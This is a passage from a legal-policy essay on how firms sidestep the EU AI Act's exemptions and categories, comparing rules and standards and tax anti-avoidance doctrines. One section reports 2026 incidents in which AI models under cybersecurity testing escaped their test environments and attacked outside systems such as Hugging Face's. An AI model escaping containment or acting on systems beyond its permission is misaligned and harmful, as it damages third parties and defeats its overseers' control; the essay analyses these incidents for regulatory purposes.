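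Colonna was writing about the proposed Act. The adopted text resolves part of the objection, since a joint project that is also meant to produce a commercial product has more than one purpose. But the developer still knows its own purpose far better than any regulator. Yew and colleagues, drawing on Colonna, also argue that the text does not clearly exclude commercial research from the exemption. A company could call its work research, keep the findings to itself and commercialise them later. Datasets reserved for research are already used commercially, sometimes deliberately through what critics call "data laundering".

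Pistillo looks for a firmer boundary in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which also distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to a pilot plant or full-scale production. Pistillo draws two criteria from this, the scale of the research and its purpose. Deliberately training a model to have a fault in order to study it would be scientific research, while looking for ways to use graphics processors more efficiently would be product research.

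Pistillo acknowledges that neither criterion is entirely satisfactory. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous project in pure science, and under EU data protection law even privately funded and applied research counts as scientific. Purpose is also unclear, because a general discovery in a company's laboratory may shape its next product.

The requirement of controlled conditions may be more useful to a drafter than either criterion. The EU's chemicals agency takes it to mean that researchers have procedures to minimise or control the exposure of people and the environment. An inspector can check the equivalent for AI, such as a test environment's network connections and the model's permissions, without having to determine what the company hopes to do with the results.

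Narrowing the exemption would also affect honest researchers, some of whom may already fall outside it. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the common practice of publishing code and models alongside papers, on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, may make scientists liable under the Act. The position paper *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* argues that the obligations could apply in many more cases than AI researchers realise.

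Colonna considers it inequitable for organisations to claim the exemption without making their results public, yet publishing may expose academics to the Act. A duty to publish would be easy to check, but the law would first have to make clear that sharing research material is not the same as marketing a product.

### Do the exemptions cover a company's internal tests?

This question became practical for the largest AI companies in 2026. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) recounts that in July, the models in one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests broke out of the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports Google's disclosure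 in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rule that developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) adds that both companies had volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and then sent formal requests for information.

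By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

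Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents of this kind. Some argue that its research exemption covers testing. The Commission told Soares's publication that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. It has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required about an earlier incident in May, when models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems. The Act could have required that report only if it covers at least some accidents during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market.

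Article 2(6) seems a weak defence for these companies. They train general-purpose models mainly to sell access to them, so science is hardly the sole purpose. Article 2(8) suits them better because it covers ordinary commercial development. It excludes research, testing and development activity, but only before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. The exclusion exists because a developer has to build and test a product before it can show that the product complies.

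The dispute therefore depends partly on when that time ends. Pistillo argues that a company may put a system into service when its own staff start using it, even if no customer has access. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo also argues that a general-purpose model can count as placed on the market once the company builds it into such an internal system, but treats whether the Act applies to internal use as an open question. A model already on sale is a simpler case, because the exclusion has ended under the wording of Article 2(8).

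A cut-off date is easier to verify than a scientific purpose. The public can see when a model goes on sale, and the company's access records should show when employees began to rely on it. Between those two dates, the developer's description still matters, because a company could call months of productive internal use extended testing. An authority would need to see what employees did with the model and whether the company used the results in its business.

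The case for exempting tests is also much weaker when a test affects outsiders. Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether or not the models responsible had reached the market. A drafter could keep the exemption for contained testing but end it when a model acts on systems whose owners have not agreed to take part. Ordinary development would remain exempt, and an investigator could determine whether a model had acted on such systems without relying on how the company described the exercise. But this limit would apply only after containment had failed, so legislators who want to prevent such accidents would also have to require containment beforehand.

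### Open-source labels

Open-source software is software that people may freely use, study, change and pass on. The Act treats it leniently because, according to its preamble, open-source AI can contribute to research, innovation and growth in the EU economy. The public gets something in return for the lighter rules, so it matters whether the developer has really shared its work.

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency duties. This exemption does little for the providers in Cases A to C. Publishing a CV-ranker's code does not change its category, and a provider that had persuaded the authorities that its tool was not high-risk would already have escaped the heaviest duties.

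Article 53(2) offers a more valuable exemption for general-purpose models. It waives the duties to prepare technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify, the provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows others to access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns during training, and information on the model's architecture and use. Models with systemic risk cannot qualify.

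Most of this is much easier to check than a scientific purpose. Anyone can read the licence and try to download the weights. The information on architecture is harder to check, since an outsider can see that a document exists but may not be able to tell what it leaves out.

Developers can still call a model open while withholding what others need, a practice known as "open-washing". Yew and colleagues list withheld components, missing documentation, sign-up forms and restrictive licences as tactics, and cite a complaint that the EU AI Act never defines a free and open-source licence. Some of these tactics should already fail under Article 53(2). For example, the exemption requires a licence that allows modification, so a model whose licence forbids it should not qualify, whatever the developer calls the model.

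A developer could also meet the conditions for the open-source exemption by publishing a model that needs hardware few companies can afford, or by releasing it without the safety classifiers and watermarking tools that would make it usable on the EU market. Yew and colleagues present these as strategies that nobody has yet studied, so it is unclear how common they are. Article 53(2) also does not require the developer to publish the training data itself, so a model can count as open even if outsiders cannot reproduce it or examine everything that went into it.

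Yew and colleagues also worry that large companies will use open releases to attract talent, draw other developers into their ecosystem and undercut competitors. This seems a weaker objection to the exemption. A company that publishes a usable model gives others something valuable even if its motives are commercial, and a test of motive would again make the exemption depend on how developers describe themselves, which the published conditions avoid. It would be better to specify more exactly what the developer has to release.

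The model in Case D already uses just little enough training compute to avoid the presumption of systemic risk. If the developer also publishes the weights under a suitable licence, it can claim the Article 53(2) exemption too, unless the Commission classifies the model as posing systemic risk on other grounds. A model as capable as those with the heaviest duties would then have fewer duties than an ordinary closed model, and the developer could obtain this result without making a false statement.

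## Rules, standards and the room each leaves for avoidance

The dispute over whether an authority may look past a provider's documents is part of an older debate in legal theory about rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, and a duty to drive reasonably is a standard. Lawyers usually expect rules to give more certainty and standards more flexibility, but this becomes less reliable once people arrange their affairs in response to the law.

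### When the law gets its content

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when someone works out which conduct is acceptable. Legislators do this once for a rule, before people act. A court or regulator does it for a standard afterwards, when a case comes up and it has to decide whether what somebody did was reasonable.

Kaplow separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. Rules and standards can each be simple or complex, though people often use "rule" to mean a long, precise law and "standard" to mean a short, vague one. Some invented laws on recruitment software show the four combinations.

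| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk | Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk if it handles over 200 applicants a year, unless every post lasts under a month |
| Standard | Software that poses an unreasonable danger to applicants is high-risk | The court weighs twelve factors, including the number of applicants, the effect of a low rank and the quality of human review |

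A rule is over-inclusive when it covers conduct that does not cause the harm it is meant to prevent, and under-inclusive when it misses conduct that does. The speed limit stops a careful driver from doing 60 on an empty road at dawn, yet lets everyone do 50 on ice. The AI Act's compute threshold has the same two faults. A developer that wastes computing power could exceed 10²⁵ operations and produce a mediocre model, while the developer in Case D produces an excellent one and stays below the threshold.

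These errors come partly from simplicity. Legislators could write exceptions for empty and icy roads. The speed limit would then fit the danger better but take longer to draft and learn. The Article 6(3) filter is an exception of this kind.

### A worked comparison of costs

According to Kaplow, rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply. The better choice therefore depends heavily on how often the question arises. Suppose a rule costs €1,000,000 to write and €1,000 to apply in each case, while a standard costs €100,000 to write and €10,000 to apply. For *n* cases, the two cost the same when

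1,000,000 + 1,000*n* = 100,000 + 10,000*n*

which gives *n* = 100. Beyond 100 cases the rule is cheaper.

| Number of cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | €1,020,000 | €300,000 |
| 100 | €1,100,000 | €1,100,000 |
| 1,000 | €2,000,000 | €10,100,000 |

A "case" here includes any time a company pays a lawyer to find out which category its product belongs in, even if the matter never reaches a court, because the company bears the cost of applying the law. On these figures, recruitment software should have a rule because it is common, while a standard would suit an unusual new product made by two companies.

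Kaplow points out that people's conduct is more likely to reflect a rule when they can find out cheaply how it applies to their plans. A small software firm may pay €1,000 for a clear answer, but it will probably guess if advice costs €10,000 and the lawyer can offer only a prediction.

### How rare errors become common

The calculation above assumes that the same products come to market whichever form the law takes. David Weisbach, an American tax scholar, challenged that assumption for tax law in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). Someone drafting a simple rule concentrates on common transactions and accepts that it will treat a few unusual ones wrongly. Taxpayers then look for the unusual transactions that the rule taxes too lightly and switch to them, so errors that the drafter accepted because they were rare become common.

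Avoidance can reverse the cost comparison between rules and standards. Suppose companies release 1,000 risky recruitment products a year, and each one that escapes the high-risk category does €50,000 of harm. Before anyone knows the rule, its gap covers 2% of the products. Under a standard, the authorities wrongly leave 5% out of the category because they have to judge each case afresh. But within a few years of companies reading the rule, 30% of the products fit its gap.

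| | Cost of writing and applying the law | Products that escape | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, before companies adapt | €2,000,000 | 20 | €1,000,000 | €3,000,000 |
| Rule, after companies adapt | €2,000,000 | 300 | €15,000,000 | €17,000,000 |
| Standard | €10,100,000 | 50 | €2,500,000 | €12,600,000 |

On these figures, the rule is the better choice until about 21% of the products fall into its gap. A drafter who tested it on last year's market would have found it cheaper and more accurate than the standard. The totals also leave out what companies spend on lawyers and redesign, which produces nothing of value to anyone else.

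The example favours the standard because it holds the 5% constant, when companies will also try to look reasonable. But the authority decides after it has seen the arrangement, so it can respond to a trick that a rule-maker would have had to foresee.

The more it costs to use a gap in a rule, the fewer companies will use it. If high-risk status costs a company €200,000 and escaping it takes a €500,000 redesign, the company will accept the status. If escaping takes only a new brochure, nearly every company can afford to escape. Companies may therefore make little use of a gap in a rule about physical features for years, but exploit a gap in a rule about descriptions almost at once. The developer in Case D has to do some difficult engineering. The company in Case A needs only a copywriter, though it may lose some customers who no longer understand what it is selling.

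Legislators usually respond to a gap in the rules by adding another. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) gives an example from British national insurance, a charge on wages that employers and employees both pay. Financial firms avoided the charge by paying bonuses in shares, which staff could turn into cash immediately. The government then extended the charge to payments in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". Firms switched to fine wine, which was also easy to sell but was not traded on a recognised exchange.

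Each patch can look worthwhile when it is proposed. Suppose a patch costs €200,000 to write and adds €200 to the cost of applying the law to each of the 1,000 products, for a total of €400,000. If it shrinks the gap from 30% back to 2%, it prevents €14 million of harm. If companies simply move to a neighbouring gap, it prevents no harm, and every honest company still has a longer law to read. Weisbach concluded that rules in tax law tend to become more complex than standards, contrary to what most people would expect. A patch that discourages avoidance can still justify the added complexity, but it is hard to predict which patches will do so.

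### Creative compliance

McBarnet calls this conduct "creative compliance", meaning compliance with the letter of a law that undermines the policy behind it. It largely overlaps with what tax lawyers call avoidance, but McBarnet finds it in any field where people have the motive and resources to resist the law legally. Drawing on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators in Britain and Australia, McBarnet argues that people who practise creative compliance look for gaps, exemptions they can restructure themselves to fit, and precise definitions and thresholds. Precision helps them because they can see exactly what to change.

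In 1980s Britain, for example, a parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its own accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of its board. To avoid meeting either test, A took half the shares and its bank took the other half, in a different class. Each appointed half the directors, but A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, so A controlled every decision while B's debts stayed out of A's accounts. Accountants called such a company an "orphan subsidiary", and household-name companies routinely used the device.

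Parliament replaced the definition in 1989 with a much broader one. The new test was whether the parent had a "participating interest" in the other company and actually exercised control over it, and legislators refused to define these terms further. Companies responded by setting up joint ventures owned equally by two partners. Each partner claimed that neither of them actually exercised control, so the venture appeared in neither set of accounts. The broader test made avoidance harder to plan, but companies studied its wording as closely as they had studied the old definition.

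The accounting regulators also tried a more general principle that required companies to report the substance of their transactions. It took nine years and four drafts to adopt, as critics kept objecting that it was vague and impractical. When critics demanded guidance, the regulators added detailed examples, which some companies treated as new rules. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI could have the same effect. It helps an honest provider to learn that a system that flags contradictions in finished text can be exempt, but a dishonest one can copy that description into its technical file.

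An agency may also leave a standard unused. The panel that enforced the new British accounting regime announced that it would override technical compliance whenever accounts failed to give a "true and fair view". By 2001 it had never used the power for that purpose, and it had invoked the substance principle only once, against a small company. The panel's chairman considered its powers "draconian". Officials also feared that a judge might narrow a principle they valued, or that a company would demand compensation for damage to its reputation.

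Even a case that the authorities won could help companies avoid the rules. In 1981 they prosecuted directors who had included in their group accounts a company that they effectively controlled but had not fully acquired. Other companies later cited the case to argue that they had to apply the definition of a subsidiary strictly and therefore leave their orphan subsidiaries out.

McBarnet accepts that uncertainty about a regulator's powers may make companies more cautious, though the effect can fade if the regulator never acts. She shows that avoidance survived the move to broader principles but does not measure whether it became less common, so the evidence does not settle how much more cautious companies became. She concludes that changing the law will not be enough while companies and their advisers treat it as material they can work to their advantage.

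### Why more precision can bring less certainty

Regulators often answer complaints about vagueness by adding detail. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) tested the assumption behind this practice in a study of nursing-home regulation and found that inspectors do not necessarily enforce precise rules more consistently than vague standards.

They call the result a reliability paradox, because the pursuit of reliability in one part of the law can make the whole less reliable. American inspectors worked with hundreds of specific requirements. Each might be easy to check, but no inspector could check all of them properly, so the outcome for a nursing home depended on which ones its inspector happened to pursue. Australian inspectors had only a few dozen broad requirements and could at least consider every one.

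Braithwaite and Braithwaite also distinguish reliability from validity. A 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long is reliable, because its measurements are consistent, but not valid, because they are always wrong. An AI law could have the same fault if every inspector agreed on what a provider's manual said but the manual misdescribed the product.

John Braithwaite developed the argument into a general theory in *Rules and Principles* (2002). Rules give more certainty when the conduct is simple and stable and does not involve large economic interests. When the conduct is complex and changing and a lot of money is at stake, principles tend to give more certainty, because detailed rules multiply, conflict and create opportunities for avoidance. *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design* takes a different approach but supports part of this theory, arguing that beyond a certain point,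 added complexity reduces legal certainty.

AI seems to meet all of Braithwaite's conditions for preferring principles. But a broad principle gives certainty only if the people who apply it understand it in roughly the same way. The law firm Gowling WLG observes that principles work well for English solicitors because most have an intuitive sense of acceptable conduct, and that such agreement may be limited in AI. Nursing-home inspectors probably share a fair idea of good care, but a regulator, a start-up and a recruitment agency are less likely to agree on what makes a CV-ranking tool acceptable, at least in the law's early years.

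### The case for rules

Precisely drafted rules tell companies in advance what they can and cannot do, according to a review of regulatory approaches published by the UK government. AI providers need to know this before they start selling, because a company that first learns from a court judgment that its product was high-risk cannot recreate the logs it should have kept.

Rules also help authorities treat like cases alike. Two firms that sell the same CV-ranking software should have the same duties, regardless of which official handles the case or how well each firm gets on with the regulator. Avoidance weakens this benefit, since the firm with better lawyers may find a gap that the other misses. But better lawyers also give a firm an advantage under a standard, because they can help persuade a court that its product is reasonable.

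In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) considers certainty and predictability often overstated as arguments for rules, and concentrates on how rules allocate power. A rule leaves the important choice to the legislature and gives officials less room to substitute their own, whereas a standard passes much of that choice to whoever decides the case, as it did to the FDA over blood pressure readings. An official who can widen a category to catch an evasive company can also narrow it for a favoured one. Someone who distrusts the regulator may therefore accept a rule with known gaps.

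Standards also encourage a kind of strategic behavior that rules prevent. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that decides whether banks must hold extra capital. The extra capital makes the banking system safer but costs some banks more than others, and only the bank itself knows its cost. The regulator must set one requirement for all banks.

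In an invented example, the safety benefit is worth 10 per bank, and the capital costs 6 for a low-cost bank and 15 for a high-cost one. Requiring the capital therefore gains society 4 for each low-cost bank and loses it 5 for each high-cost bank. A regulator that uses a rule has to rely on its estimate of the share of banks that are low-cost, and should require the capital if that estimate exceeds 5/9, or about 56%.

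Under a standard, the banks act first and the regulator decides afterwards what was adequate. If there are many small banks, this can work better than a rule, because the regulator can learn something about their costs from their choices and no single bank can influence the outcome. A dominant bank can exploit this order. Suppose it has low compliance costs but holds little capital anyway, and correcting this later would cost an extra 5. Compliance would then cost 11 in total, more than the benefit of 10, so a regulator that weighs costs and benefits will leave the bank alone. The bank knew this when it made its choice. A rule announced beforehand would have prevented this.

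Kotowski, Weisbach and their co-author assume that the regulator enforces rules perfectly, which they say excludes the kind of rule avoidance Weisbach described in 1999. Their model therefore shows that a rule protects a regulator from being manipulated before it decides, but it does not show that companies will be unable to sidestep the rule afterwards.

The size of the companies should affect the choice between rules and standards. Only a few developers train the most powerful general-purpose models, and a standard would let each of them build first and argue later that changes had become too expensive, which is a reason to fix at least some of their duties in advance. Recruitment software has many sellers, so an authority could learn from their conduct under a standard with less risk that any one of them would distort the result.

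### Is a list of intended uses a rule?

Annex III of the AI Act looks like a rule. The legislature chose the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, before companies had to comply, and a provider can read the list before it starts work. Whether Annex III is a rule under Kaplow's definition depends on how much of its content is left to determine after the provider has acted.

The list can be a rule even if applying it requires finding out what a provider intended, just as a speed limit is a rule even though the police have to measure the car's speed. It would be fully a rule if the law had already settled what counts as an intended use and which evidence can prove it. On the narrower reading of Article 3(12), the law has largely done so, because an inspector compares the provider's documents with the annex. But the provider writes those documents, so it can easily avoid the list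 by changing how it describes the system.

On the wider reading, an authority may infer the intention from other evidence, but nobody has yet decided how much weight to give a customer list, or how specific a sales pitch must be to show a purpose. The Commission's draft guidelines and the filter's condition on preparatory tasks leave similar questions open. Courts and authorities will have to answer all these questions case by case.

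On the wider reading, the list is mostly a standard in the form of a rule. It fixes the sensitive fields in advance but leaves the connection between a product and a field to be decided later. Some cases, such as a program openly sold for ranking CVs, are as clear as they would be under a rule. The uncertainty mostly concerns products with vague or conflicting descriptions, which are the ones a developer seeking to avoid the category would choose to make.

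This combination can be expensive. Providers have to classify their own systems, so each of them pays the high cost of interpreting a standard. The less scrupulous ones can act on the narrow reading until a court rejects it. Kaplow's comparison suggests settling the common cases in advance. Legislators could specify that software which takes applicants' CVs and returns a ranking or score is high-risk, whatever its provider calls it. That rule would cover the "document organiser" in Case A without any inquiry into intention. Its maker could still try to avoid the rule by changing the output, perhaps by highlighting some CVs in green instead of numbering them, and a standard would be needed to cover that.

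## How tax law looks past the taxpayer's label

Tax authorities dealt with people who used labels to escape rules long before AI regulators did. In the 1930s, American courts began to supplement detailed tax rules with a broader standard. Under this standard, a court may disregard an arrangement that fits the wording of a tax statute but is not the kind of arrangement the statute was meant to cover. Lawyers call the general idea substance over form, meaning that legal treatment follows what an arrangement does, not what it is called. Several countries have since put a similar standard into legislation.

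### Gregory v. Helvering

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. United Mortgage could have given her the shares as a dividend, but she would then have owed income tax on their full value. She used a different method, which the Supreme Court reviewed in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935).

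1. On 18 September she set up a new company in Delaware, the Averill Corporation.
2. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to Gregory.
3. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, which handed her its only assets, the Monitor shares.
4. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33.

Averill never did any other business. Gregory deducted a cost of $57,325.45 and reported the remaining $76,007.88 as a capital gain, which was taxed much less than a dividend.

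Gregory relied on an exemption for company reorganisations. Under the Revenue Act of 1928, a shareholder who received shares "in pursuance of a plan of reorganization" owed no tax on receiving them. The Act defined a reorganisation to include a transfer by one company of part of its assets to another, provided that the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. The transfer to Averill met every element of this definition, because United Mortgage had transferred part of its assets and Gregory, United Mortgage's only shareholder, owned all of Averill.

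The tax commissioner ignored Averill and taxed Gregory as if she had received a dividend equal to the whole sale price. The Board of Tax Appeals sided with her, but the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934). Judge Learned Hand accepted that a more detailed statute leaves less room for interpretation, and that nobody has a patriotic duty to increase their own taxes. But he wrote that the facts could match the dictionary definition of every term in the statute even if Congress had not meant to cover the transaction.

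The Supreme Court agreed. It confirmed that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits, and said that Gregory's motive would not have counted against her if she had really carried out a reorganisation. The test was whether she had done "the thing which the statute intended". The Court took the statute to mean the reorganisation of a business. Averill was a validly created company, but it had no business, and its only function was to transfer shares from United Mortgage to Gregory.

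The Court interpreted one word in light of the exemption's purpose, which is a narrower reasoning than the case's reputation might suggest. It did not find that Gregory had lied, since each step took place as her papers described, and it did not object to saving tax. The maker of the "document organiser" in Case A is in a similar position, because its tool does put documents in order.

### Four doctrines

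Courts later developed several overlapping doctrines from *Gregory*. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* explains that courts can use them to deny a tax benefit even when a transaction meets the provision's literal requirements.

| Doctrine | What the court does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substance over form | Taxes the real arrangement instead of the one on paper | A company negotiates the sale of an asset, then passes it to its two shareholders as a dividend so that they can complete the sale. The court taxes the company as the seller. |
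| Business purpose | Ignores a step that serves no purpose except saving tax | An owner creates a company for six days to move shares from another company to herself. The court ignores the new company. |
| Step transaction | Treats linked steps as one | Gifts to children are tax-free but gifts to cousins are not. A man gives land to his son, who passes it to a cousin the next day as agreed, and the court taxes a gift to the cousin. |
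| Economic substance | Refuses a benefit from a transaction that changes nothing except the tax bill | A man borrows to buy savings bonds that earn less than the loan costs, because he can deduct the interest. The court refuses the deduction. |

The examples for substance over form and economic substance are based on Supreme Court decisions of 1945 and 1960. The Tax Court discusses these decisions in a short history of the subject in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025). The doctrines overlap, and *Gregory* could serve as an example in almost any row.

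Courts have also upheld arrangements that saved tax. In *Frank Lyon* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted a transaction in which a company bought a building and leased it back to the seller. Several independent parties had taken part, and business and regulatory pressures, as well as tax, had shaped the deal.

### The two-part test and its penalties

For decades, American appeals courts disagreed about how to test economic substance. Some required both a real economic effect and a purpose other than tax. Others were satisfied with either, and a third group weighed various factors. Congress settled this in 2010 by adding section 7701(o) to the tax code. When the doctrine is relevant to a transaction, the transaction now has economic substance only if

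- it changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and
- the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, again apart from federal income tax.

A taxpayer might try to make an artificial scheme pass by adding a little real business to it. Suppose a scheme produces $1,000,000 in tax benefits and an expected profit of $5,000 before tax. Under the US Internal Revenue Service's *Notice 2010-62* (2010), the profit counts only if it is substantial relative to the tax benefits, with both measured in present value. A rule on AI categories would need a comparable test to prevent token features, such as a human reviewer who approves everything, from changing a system's category.

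A taxpayer who fails the test pays the missing tax plus a penalty of 20% of it, or 40% if they did not adequately disclose the relevant facts to the IRS. Congress removed the usual defence of reasonable cause, so a taxpayer can't escape the penalty by showing that a reputable lawyer approved the scheme. The IRS declined to publish general guidance on which types of transaction the doctrine covers, or to rule on individual transactions in advance.

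### When is the doctrine relevant?

Section 7701(o) applies only to a transaction "to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant", and courts must decide relevance as if the section had never been enacted. The instruction is awkward because earlier courts had not treated relevance as a separate question. Courts in two recent cases have reached different answers.

*Patel* concerned an eye surgeon in Texas who set up two small insurance companies to insure his own businesses. The businesses could deduct the premiums from their taxable profits, and a small insurer could choose to pay tax only on its investment income. Between 2013 and 2016, the businesses paid his insurers just over $4.5 million. They also kept their ordinary commercial policies, which covered many of the same risks for between $68,000 and $106,000 a year. His assistant once emailed to ask for the maximum the businesses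 could pay in. Much of the money his insurers paid into a shared risk pool came back to them within a year.

In November 2025 the Tax Court, which specialises in federal tax disputes, held that deciding whether the doctrine is relevant is a separate step from applying the two-part test. Otherwise, the word "relevant" in the statute would be redundant. The court relied on precedent to find the doctrine relevant to the surgeon's insurance arrangement, since earlier courts had applied it to such arrangements, including a very similar one. The surgeon's arrangement then failed both parts of the test, and he owed penalties. Federal Tax Procedure (2026), a blog on tax litigation, reports that a Tax Court judge has since considered the relevance step in a dispute involving Royalty Management Insurance.

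In the second case, Liberty Global, an American telecommunications company with a British parent, planned to sell its stake in the Belgian operator Telenet to that parent at a gain of $2.4 billion. Its advisers had noticed a mismatch in the 2017 tax reform. The gain could count as a deductible dividend up to the amount of Telenet's accumulated earnings. Other provisions would normally have taxed those earnings, but only if Telenet still had a direct American shareholder on the last day of the year.

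Liberty Global carried out a plan it called Project Soy over four days in December 2018. Three internal steps created $4.8 billion of earnings for Telenet on paper, and the sale followed before the year ended. The US Treasury issued a regulation to close the loophole, but a district court struck it down because the Treasury had skipped the required public consultation. Without that regulation, the government had to rely on the economic substance doctrine.

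Liberty Global conceded that the first three steps of Project Soy had neither changed its economic position nor served any substantial purpose except tax. It argued only that the economic substance doctrine was not relevant, because it had complied with the tax code and because some of the steps were ordinary choices about company structure that the doctrine leaves alone. In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), decided in April, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit rejected both arguments by two votes to one. It held that the doctrine is relevant when taxpayers use the code mechanically "to obtain a benefit not intended by Congress". It also judged Project Soy as a whole because, the majority warned, advisers would otherwise protect any scheme by including a few ordinary steps. The company lost its claim to a refund of about $110 million, though the court imposed no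 penalty.

Judge Allison Eid dissented. She read the earlier cases as using the doctrine to interpret statutory words that depend on economic reality, such as "loss" or "indebtedness". In her view, a court can ask whether a supposed loss was really a loss, but it has no general power to cancel results that Congress failed to foresee. In August the full court refused to rehear the case, and Eid repeated her objection in a dissent that two other judges joined (*Liberty Global v. United States*, 2026).

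The government won both cases, but the courts reasoned differently. The Tax Court relies on the kinds of transaction that courts have examined before, which gives taxpayers some warning but may offer little help with a new kind of transaction. The Tenth Circuit relies on the statute's purpose, which covers new kinds of transaction but requires the court to know what the legislature wanted. Recruitment software has no line of earlier cases, so an AI authority could at first rely only on the statute's purpose.

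### General anti-avoidance rules

American judges created their doctrines, and Congress later wrote one of them into statute. Elsewhere, legislatures have enacted a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), which cancels the advantage of arrangements that comply with the wording of tax law but defeat its purpose. The British, Canadian and Australian versions differ in how much the state has to prove.

| | United Kingdom | Canada | Australia |
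|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2013 | 1988 | 1981 |
| Tax purpose required | One of the main purposes | One of the main purposes; until 2024, the primary purpose | The sole or dominant purpose |
| Further test | Nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as reasonable | The arrangement frustrates the aim of the provisions used | No separate test of abuse |
| Penalty | 60% of the tax advantage | 25% of the tax benefit, since 2024 | Usually 50% of the tax avoided |

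The British rule protects the taxpayer the most. Under section 207 of the *Finance Act 2013*, an arrangement is abusive if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions. Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. A judge who finds a scheme unreasonable must also conclude that no reasonable person could take the opposite view, so the taxpayer wins if respectable opinion is divided. The court considers all the circumstances, including whether the results are consistent with the principles behind the provisions.

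Hatjantonas (2012) traces the test to a 2011 report by the barrister Graham Aaronson. Aaronson proposed protecting any arrangement that one could reasonably regard as a reasonable exercise of the choices the tax Acts offer. The government's draft instead used the test to define which arrangements the rule catches, and it dropped the mention of choices. The difference may be mostly emphasis, though Aaronson's wording reminds a judge that tax law often offers a choice.

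As a further check, the UK tax authority, HMRC, must obtain an opinion from an advisory panel of independent experts before using the rule. Courts must take into account the opinion and any official guidance that the panel has approved, but the opinion does not bind them. The panel's first published opinion, in 2017, went against a scheme for rewarding people in gold bullion, which closely resembled the fine-wine bonuses that McBarnet described. In its guidance, HMRC gives examples of arrangements that the rule covers and others that it does not, and stresses that the rule targets only abusive schemes. HMRC can still challenge milder avoidance by other means.

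Canadian courts ask whether the taxpayer received a tax benefit, whether the transaction was an avoidance transaction (one with a sufficiently strong tax purpose), and whether it was abusive. To decide whether it was abusive, the court first identifies the object, spirit and purpose of the provisions and then determines whether the result frustrates them.

The Supreme Court of Canada's 2023 decision in *Deans Knight* shows how far the third question can reach. A company that had given up its old business held about C$90 million in unused losses and other deductions. Canadian law restricts the use of old losses after someone else acquires control of a company, which normally means acquiring a majority of the votes. An investor avoided buying a majority but obtained by contract much of the influence that a majority would have given it. It also arranged for the company to start an investment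 business whose profits the old losses could shelter. The British orphan subsidiaries used a similar method to stay just outside a definition of control.

The Supreme Court accepted that the investor had not acquired control in the legal sense. It applied the GAAR anyway, because Parliament had meant to stop outsiders from taking over a company to use its losses. The one dissenting judge thought Parliament had deliberately chosen a clear test of control and that the court should respect it. The same objection would arise for any AI category with an exact boundary.

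Parliament strengthened the rule in 2024. It can now apply when a tax benefit is only one of the main purposes of a transaction, and a significant lack of economic substance is a sign of abuse. The amendments also introduced the penalty and gave the authorities three more years to reassess a taxpayer. A taxpayer can avoid both by disclosing the transaction beforehand.

Under Part IVA of Australia's Income Tax Assessment Act 1936, the tax commissioner can cancel a tax benefit if it would be reasonable to conclude that somebody entered into a scheme with the dominant purpose of obtaining it. The Act lists eight matters that decide this, such as how the parties carried out the scheme, its timing, and its form and substance. An outsider could examine all eight. In *Hart* (2004), a couple took out one loan for both a home and a rental property. They directed all their repayments to the home part,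 on which they could not deduct interest, while deductible interest built up on the rental part. The lender had marketed the product as a "wealth optimiser". The High Court held that Part IVA applied, even though the loan was real and the couple needed the money.

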